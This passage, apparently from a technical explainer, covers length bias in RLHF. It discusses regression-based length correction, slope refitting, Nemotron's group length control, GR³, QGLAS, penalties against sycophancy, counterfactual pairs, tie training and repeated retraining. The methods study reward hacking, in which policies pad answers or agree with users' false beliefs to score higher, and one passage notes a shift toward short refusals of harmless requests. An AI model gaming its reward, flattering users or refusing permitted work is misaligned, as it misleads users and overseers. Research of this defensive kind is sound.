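Suppose the base policy's answers to a prompt average 200 words with a standard deviation of 50, and their rewards have a standard deviation of 0.02. The trained policy's answer is 300 words long, 2 standard deviations above that average, and its reward is 0.170. If k is 0.3, the corrected reward is 0.170 − 0.3 × 2 × 0.02 = 0.158.

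The procedure fits the line on the policy's own responses, so a shift between the reference data and the policy can't spoil the fit. But the corrected score has essentially no linear correlation with length for any policy, however strongly training made that policy's reward depend on length. The slope k reflects that dependence, so a report that gives only the corrected score leaves it out. Each policy also gets its own slope, so the same 300-word answer with the same reward would score 0.182 for another policy with k = −0.3.

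The choice of control can change which method looks best. On UltraFeedback prompts, the Llama policy trained with Matrenok and colleagues' own method, QRPO, had a lower raw reward than one trained with SimPO (0.1504 against 0.1539) but a higher length-corrected reward (0.1556 against 0.1535). Length control raised the QRPO policy's reward but lowered its AlpacaEval win rate from 65.6% to 49.8%. The reward may have risen because the policy's answers were long and k was negative, so that subtracting the line favored longer answers. The two benchmarks use different prompts and judges, but the example shows that length control can move scores in opposite directions.

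The procedure also needs variation in length. If a policy pads every answer by exactly two standard deviations, no slope can be estimated. If the padding is nearly uniform, the estimate of k is mostly noise, and the score may still include most of the reward from padding.

### What to report

A developer should report the raw score next to the controlled one, along with the fitted slope and the data used to fit it. With only the controlled score, readers can't distinguish a policy with a raw win rate of 66% and a controlled rate of 50% from one that scores 50% on both. When comparing several policies, it also helps to apply one common slope to all of them and check whether the ranking changes.

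To judge whether the control is reliable, the developer needs the full distribution of length differences on the test prompts, not just the average length. The distribution shows how often the policy's answer is shorter than, about as long as, or longer than its opponent's. If almost all the policy's answers are longer, the controlled score is an extrapolation. The developer can then request shorter and longer answers from both policies, as *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* suggests for AlpacaEval, and report how the result varies with the request.

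A simple way to control for length without regression is to compare the two policies only on prompts where their answers differ in length by less than, say, 10%. Evaluators should report how many prompts remain and what type they are, since the policies may write answers of similar length mainly to easy questions. Comparing an AI judge's verdicts with human judgments on a sample of these pairs can show whether the AI judge has biases besides length.

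All of these scores use the policy's own answers, so the limit on fixed benchmarks from the theorem on audit data doesn't apply to them. But a controlled win rate still doesn't measure what else changed. Lamparth and colleagues recommend measuring confidence and sycophancy, and Arena's experience suggests tracking formatting and sentiment too. Tests with known answers, such as MixEval-Hard, provide a check that doesn't depend on a judge's style preferences.

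## Keeping the correction valid during training

Once training has moved a policy away from the reference data, the developer can refit the correction, constrain the policy directly, make the reward model less sensitive to length, or collect new comparisons. These repairs differ in what they hold fixed and in how much work they take, from running a regression to a new round of human labeling.

### Refitting the slope on current responses

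The fix that takes the least compute is to sample from the current policy at regular intervals, regress reward on length within each prompt, and subtract the new slope times length from the reward. If the steps between refits are small enough, this keeps average length constant. That claim rests on a short derivation from the drift formula, not on an experiment.

Take one prompt and a current policy π_t. By the drift formula, a small training step of size ε on the corrected reward r − bz changes average length by approximately

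$$\varepsilon\,\mathrm{Cov}_t(z,\, r - bz) = \varepsilon\,\big[\mathrm{Cov}_t(z,r) - b\,\mathrm{Var}_t(z)\big].$$

This is zero when b = Cov_t(z, r)/Var_t(z), which is the least-squares slope on the current policy's responses.

The refitted slope is also the Lagrange multiplier for a constraint on average length. Suppose the developer looks for the step that gains the most reward, minus a KL penalty of weight 1/ε for moving away from π_t, while average length stays the same. A multiplier λ, the penalty per unit of length that makes the constraint hold, turns this into unconstrained optimization of r − λz with the same KL penalty. The solution multiplies each probability by exp(ε(r − λz)), and for small ε it keeps average length the same only if λ equals the refitted slope, Cov_t(z, r)/Var_t(z).

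If training also penalizes distance from the base policy, that penalty can push length up or down, so the developer should subtract the penalty from the reward before fitting the slope.

In the earlier example, half of the base policy's answers are 100 tokens long and score 0, and the other half are 500 tokens long and score +2 or −2 equally often. Without refitting, the share of long answers rises from 50% to 79% at β = 1. With continuous refitting, the slope starts at zero but grows as the bad long answers disappear, and the share stays at 50%. The policy still improves, since 98% of its long answers are now good.

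Refitting also prevents lengthening that would improve the answers. In this example, half of the answers remain short and score 0, so the average reward at β = 1 is 0.96, compared with 1.52 without refitting. If the high scores are accurate, refitting lowers the average quality of the answers by that difference.

The correction holds only the average length fixed. Suppose answers of 100, 200 and 300 words are equally likely, and the reward is 1 for 100 or 300 words and 0 for 200. The slope of reward against length is zero throughout training, but at β = 0.5 the share of 200-word answers falls from 33% to 6%. Other features, such as confidence, can also change.

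#### Noise in small groups

GRPO already samples a group of answers to each prompt, so refitting needs no extra generation. But one group gives only an imprecise estimate of the slope. If reward and length are nearly uncorrelated, a correlation estimated from 16 answers has a standard error of about 0.27, larger than most of the within-prompt correlations that Fein and colleagues measured. Subtracting a line fitted to each group also removes real signal. Even when quality is unrelated to length, chance trends account on average for one fifteenth of the variance in quality among 16 answers and one seventh among 8.

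A single within-prompt slope estimated from a whole batch is much more precise. With 128 prompts and 16 answers each, the standard error falls to about 0.02. However, average length then stays fixed only over the batch, not for each prompt.

### Length terms in deployed training

NVIDIA's Nemotron models use a related method whose strength is set in advance. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes training with GRPO on 128 prompts per step and 16 responses per prompt. A large language model judge compares pairs of responses and scores each from 1 to 5. Responses quickly grew longer under this reward. Most of the growth was in the reasoning before the answer, which is not included in the judge's input, so the report does not classify it as reward hacking.

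The remedy, group relative length control, scores the length of each response's reasoning and answer separately, from 0 for the longest in the group to 1 for the shortest. It subtracts the group's average from each score, multiplies by 0.5 and adds the result to the reward. The response with the shortest reasoning and the one with the shortest answer each earn another 0.5 points only if their quality score reaches the group's 80th percentile. According to the report, verbosity fell by 30% during training without a loss of accuracy.

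Unlike a refitted slope, this term does not depend on how strongly the reward favors length, so it pushes answers shorter even if the reward has no length bias. It also divides by the range of lengths in the group, so the longest and shortest answers are scored 0.5 points apart whether they differ by 10 tokens or 10,000.

NVIDIA reused the method in its later model, *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026). One run in *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) at first penalized only very long responses that scored no better than their group's average. A small group-relative length term was added late in training.

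Another method, GR³, multiplies the reward by a factor that depends on the response's length relative to its group. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), plain GRPO raised Qwen3-8B's average response length on the Arena-Hard benchmark from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. With GR³, the average was 1,178 tokens, and the benchmark score rose from 77.2 to 92.8.

Weng, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude*, tested both methods under stronger pressure for brevity. They focused on the advantage, the group-relative score whose sign decides whether training makes a response more or less likely. When they applied GR³ to stored groups of responses, it reversed the sign of 11.7% of advantages under a reward model's graded scores, but only 0.3% when they first converted each score to one of two values. Graded scores within a group are often close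 together, so a small length term can outweigh the difference in quality.

The paper's own method, QGLAS, calculates advantages from quality alone. It then adds a bonus only to responses that already have a positive advantage and are shorter than the average for that group, so no advantage can change sign. The bonus is smaller when the responses in that group differ clearly in quality. The table compares the methods with training on quality alone, at settings that shorten responses by about a third.

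| Method | Qwen3-4B: change in length | Qwen3-4B: quality gain kept | GLM-4.7-Flash: change in length | GLM-4.7-Flash: quality gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GR³ | −33% | 75.5% | −34% | 70.2% |
| Nemotron's length control | −32% | 74.9% | −32% | 68.3% |
| QGLAS | −32% | 102.0% | −32% | 98.4% |

This is good evidence that how a length term enters the update matters, at least when the aim is to shorten responses. All three methods left responses about 25% shorter than the starting model's, so the experiment does not show how they compare when the aim is to hold length steady. "Quality gain" is also an average, which obscures a drop in one score. Training on quality alone raised the two scores that GPT-4.1 judged but lowered GLM-4.7-Flash's score on IFBench, a test of following precise instructions, from 53.0 to 40.1, and none of the length controls reversed that drop.

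### The smallest correction that prevents drift

Shapira and colleagues derive the correction from the constraint. Their feature A is 1 if a response agrees with a user's false belief and 0 if it doesn't. They require that the trained policy agree no more often than the base policy. Among policies that meet this requirement, they choose the one with the smallest KL divergence from π*, the ideal policy for the uncorrected reward.

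The derivation takes three steps:

1. If π* already meets the requirement, it is the answer and no correction is necessary.
2. Otherwise, adding a multiplier for the constraint gives a solution proportional to π* × exp(−μA). It makes every agreeing response less likely by the same factor and keeps the relative probabilities within each group. Since π* is proportional to π_base × exp(r/β), this is the ideal policy for the reward r − λA, with λ = βμ.
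3. Under π*, the odds of agreement are m₁/m₀ times the base policy's odds, where m₁ and m₀ are the averages of exp(r/β) over the base policy's agreeing and disagreeing responses. The penalty has to cancel this factor exactly.

The result is

$$\lambda = \max\!\Big(0,\; \beta \log\frac{m_1}{m_0}\Big).$$

A regression would instead subtract the difference between the two groups' average rewards. The two penalties are nearly equal when β is large and diverge as a few high-scoring responses begin to dominate m₁ or m₀.

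The formula works for any yes-or-no feature, including whether an answer is 500 tokens long, as in the earlier example. In that example, regression on the base policy's samples gives a penalty of zero at every β.

| β | Slope at this point with refitting (points per 100 tokens) | Minimal penalty per long answer |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.87 |
| 1 | 0.48 | 1.33 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 1.65 |

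Refitting and the minimal penalty lead to the same policy here. Multiplying all the small refitted steps gives the ideal policy for one fixed slope, which is the average of the slopes used in those steps. At β = 1, that average is 0.33 points per 100 tokens, or 1.33 points for the extra 400 tokens.

The minimal penalty can be calculated before training, but only from the base policy's samples, and m₁ may depend on responses too rare to appear in them. Refitting needs only an ordinary covariance, but the developer has to measure it again at each step.

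Computing a separate penalty for every prompt would take a lot of computation, and the penalties might not generalize to new prompts. Shapira and colleagues therefore also derive a single penalty that keeps agreement constant on average over all prompts containing a false belief. This penalty requires a detector of agreement, such as another language model or a small classifier trained on the policy's activations. They warn that a policy may learn to exploit the detector's errors. Length is easier to penalize reliably because a program can count it exactly.

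The paper proves that the penalty is minimal but does not train a policy with it. It cites an experiment by Papadatos and Freedman in which subtracting a measured agreement signal reduced sycophancy under best-of-N. "Minimal" refers only to distance from π*, so a penalty on length can still block useful lengthening.

### Training the reward model on controlled comparisons

Refitting and constraints compensate for the reward model's errors, while training on controlled comparisons is meant to reduce them. If the reward model ignored padding, its scores would stay free of padding bias for any mix of answer lengths, and answers could still get longer when the extra words helped.

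#### Counterfactual pairs

In *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, Kim, Oh and Lee (2026) had GPT-4o-mini edit answers from 50,000 comparisons in which the preferred answer was clearly longer. Some edits changed an answer's length but kept its meaning, while others kept the length but made the content worse, for example by removing details or substituting wrong information.

They first used the edits to find biased pairs. They counted a pair as biased if changing only the length reversed a reward model's preference in more than half of the tests on that pair, which happened for 47% of pairs. They then added new comparisons for each biased pair. If the model had preferred a long answer A to a short answer B, they added one comparison in which B beats a version of A cut to B's length, and others in which A beats worse versions of itself that are equally long. The final training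 set had 412,286 comparisons.

They then trained 3-billion-parameter policies with PPO and compared them with Llama-2-7B-chat on AlpacaEval.

| Policy | Raw win rate | Length-controlled win rate | Length relative to the starting policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 25.7% | 17.0% | |
| Standard reward model | 28.5% | 19.0% | −1% |
| ODIN | 11.3% | 12.2% | −50% |
| Counterfactual pairs | 32.6% | 37.2% | −46% |

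The rise in the raw win rate is the most persuasive result, because shorter answers usually lose raw comparisons. But the reward models behind these policies were poor. On the first RewardBench, average accuracy rose only from 48.6% to 50.6%. On human comparisons where the shorter answer had won, accuracy rose from 24.9% to 49.3%, which is about chance. The training data also came only from comparisons that the longer answer had won, so it may have taught a preference for brevity, which is consistent with the policies' answers being half as long as the starting policy's.

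The labels may also be wrong. When the shortened A loses to B, Kim and colleagues infer that the model had preferred A for its verbosity. If the edit removed useful information, the original preference may have been right. A classifier checked whether the edits preserved meaning, but it rejected fewer than 1% of them.

#### Ties

Some methods, such as RRM by Liu and colleagues, add neutral pairs, in which neither response should win. Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026) analyze this idea mathematically in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* and call it tie training. A tie consists of two equally good responses that differ in nuisance features, with the winner chosen at random. If the reward model scores them two points apart, its expected loss is 1.13. Equal scores give 0.69, the lowest possible value, so training pushes the scores together.

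They prove that, in a simplified linear model, more ordinary comparisons from the same source do not remove the reliance on a nuisance feature. Ties do reduce it. Let α be the share of ordinary comparisons in the training data, and let v and v_tie be the variances of the feature difference in ordinary pairs and in ties. When these variances are the same for every nuisance feature, the remaining weight is at most this fraction of the original:

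$$\frac{\alpha v}{\alpha v + (1-\alpha)\,v_{\text{tie}}}.$$

With 25% ties, the bound is 75% if ties differ as much as ordinary pairs do, and 37.5% if the variance of their differences is five times as large. A few ties with large differences can therefore lower the bound more than many ties with small ones. The fraction never reaches zero, so a policy can still exploit the remaining reliance.

In their language-model experiment, the model had to choose the better of two hotels. Price, distance and rating determined quality, while irrelevant features such as building age and lobby size correlated with it during training. Ordinary DPO was 92% accurate on similar data but only 64% accurate when the irrelevant correlations reversed. DPO with ties was 92% and 87% accurate on the same two tests. This test is close to the reference distribution problem because the correlations change after training.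 However, the experimenters chose the change, whereas optimizing a policy would exploit whatever reliance on the irrelevant features remained.

Ties are only as reliable as the judgment that the two responses are equal. In comments on *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better*, a forum post about the work, one commenter pointed out that developers can match responses only on how good they look after careful inspection. The respondent conceded that tie training cannot improve on that standard, though it can reduce reliance on what looks good at a glance.

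In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) picked the ties with the largest score differences, because a tie that the model already scores equally teaches it nothing. With 500 ties, accuracy under reversed correlations was 92.1% on a hotel task, compared with 74.6% for randomly chosen ties. On a task where the nuisance feature was the number of emojis, accuracy was 68.4%, compared with 59.3% for randomly chosen ties.

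This suggests that a developer could keep a reward model current by making padded and concise versions of the policy's latest answers, scoring them, and training on the pairs with the largest score gaps. Padding would raise the policy's reward most on these answers. *Selective Tie Learning* did not test this method, and it lists constructing reliable ties from natural data as an open problem.

#### Reweighting the existing comparisons

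In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) change how much each existing pair counts rather than adding new pairs. They define the bias using the benchmark RM-Bench. In its easy comparisons, the correct answer is longer or more heavily formatted than the wrong one, and in its hard comparisons this is reversed.

Researchers trained a 9-billion-parameter reward model and sampled many versions of it with slightly altered parameters. If the versions that fit a certain training pair well also do well on hard comparisons, giving that pair more weight should improve accuracy on hard comparisons. The researchers measured this relationship for 74,508 pairs and solved for the weights that would make the model better on hard comparisons and worse on easy ones. They then trained again with those weights. About 5% of the weights were negative, and for these pairs they swapped the preferred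 and rejected answers.

| Test | Original weights | New weights |
|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench, easy | 87.6% | 73.6% |
| RM-Bench, hard | 42.4% | 56.6% |
| RM-Bench, overall | 66.9% | 66.4% |
| RewardBench 2 | 77.4% | 76.0% |

The gap between easy and hard comparisons shrank from 45 points to 17, with almost no change in overall accuracy. The reduced weight on 2,112 pairs caused much of the side effect described earlier, a shift toward short refusals of harmless requests. Restoring those pairs to normal weight cut the loss on easy safety comparisons from 44 points to 13 and kept the gain on hard ones.

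Measuring the pairs' effects took about 2,000 hours on high-end GPUs. The same weights raised hard accuracy by 16.0 points for a 2-billion-parameter model in the same family and by 13.6 points for a 27-billion-parameter one, but by only 2.8 points for a Llama model. A developer could therefore calculate the weights once and reuse them across a model family.

RM-Bench was both the target and the main test, and the RewardBench 2 results influenced the choice of settings. RM-Bench's restyled answers are also a kind of reference data, and a policy can learn styles they don't contain.

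### New labels and repeated retraining

When the policy writes answers unlike anything in the original comparisons, the most direct remedy is to have people judge those answers and retrain the reward model. New labels can correct errors in any feature, including features nobody thought to measure. Labeling is also the most expensive remedy, and each round produces a new policy whose answers may also need labels.

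The choice of raters still matters. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that people who judge answers to their own prompts will reward agreement more than independent raters do, because they share the misconceptions in those prompts. Raters who prefer long answers would similarly reintroduce the length bias.

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo et al., 2020) studies whether repeated retraining converges when a model's use changes the data it predicts, as when a bank's credit scores affect who defaults. The paper proves that retraining converges if the loss is smooth and strongly convex and the data respond weakly enough to a change in the model. Otherwise it may cycle or diverge. Where it converges, the final model is the best one for the data it produces, but another model, producing different data, could still be better.

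Neural reward models don't meet the convexity condition, but refitting a slope shows the mechanism. Suppose answer length is normally distributed under the base policy, and let z be an answer's length in standard deviations from that policy's average. The reward is 0.4z + 0.15z², so it rises more steeply for longer answers. In each round, the developer starts again from the base policy, trains a policy to the ideal solution, and fits the next slope on that policy's answers. The first slope, 0.3, comes from preference data and is slightly too small.

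| Round | Slope subtracted, β = 1 | Drift in length, β = 1 | Slope subtracted, β = 0.5 | Drift in length, β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | +0.14 | 0.30 | +0.50 |
| 2 | 0.44 | −0.06 | 0.55 | −0.75 |
| 3 | 0.38 | +0.03 | 0.18 | +1.13 |
| 4 | 0.41 | −0.01 | 0.74 | −1.69 |

A slope that is too small makes answers longer. The reward is steeper at those lengths, so the next slope is too large and makes answers too short. The reward is flatter there, so the following slope is too small again. At β = 1, each error is 0.43 times the size of the last, and the slope approaches 0.4. At β = 0.5, each error is 1.5 times the size of the last. The boundary is β = 0.6, where the slope alternates forever between two values.

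Smaller corrections stop the cycle. If the developer moves the slope only a fifth of the way toward each new estimate, the error at β = 0.5 halves every round. Refitting frequently during a single run has a similar effect, because the policy changes little between estimates. When retraining a reward model, developers can keep the comparisons from earlier rounds in the training set, so each new batch changes the model less.

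### A working order

The cheaper repairs come first, and each step has a sign that should stop the run:

1. **Fit the slope within prompts on the base policy's samples, then select answers by best-of-N with the corrected reward.** Stop if the selected answers are worse than those chosen with the original reward, or if padding an answer still changes its score substantially.
2. **Begin training with a large β and refit the slope from whole batches, moving only part of the way each time.** Stop if the slope keeps growing or changes sign, even if average length is steady. The reward model then treats length differently on the new answers.
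3. **At every checkpoint, measure the spread of lengths, the other nuisance features and quality on tasks with known answers.** Stop if the corrected reward rises while quality falls, and return to the last good checkpoint.
4. **If the slope has moved, make padded and concise versions of the policy's current answers and retrain the reward model on them as ties.** Stop if accuracy falls on ordinary comparisons where the longer answer is known to be better, since the ties are then removing information about quality.
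5. **If quality still falls, collect new labels on the policy's answers from independent raters and retrain on old and new comparisons together.** Stop if average length swings in alternate directions by growing amounts from one round to the next. Use a larger β or smaller updates before paying for another round.
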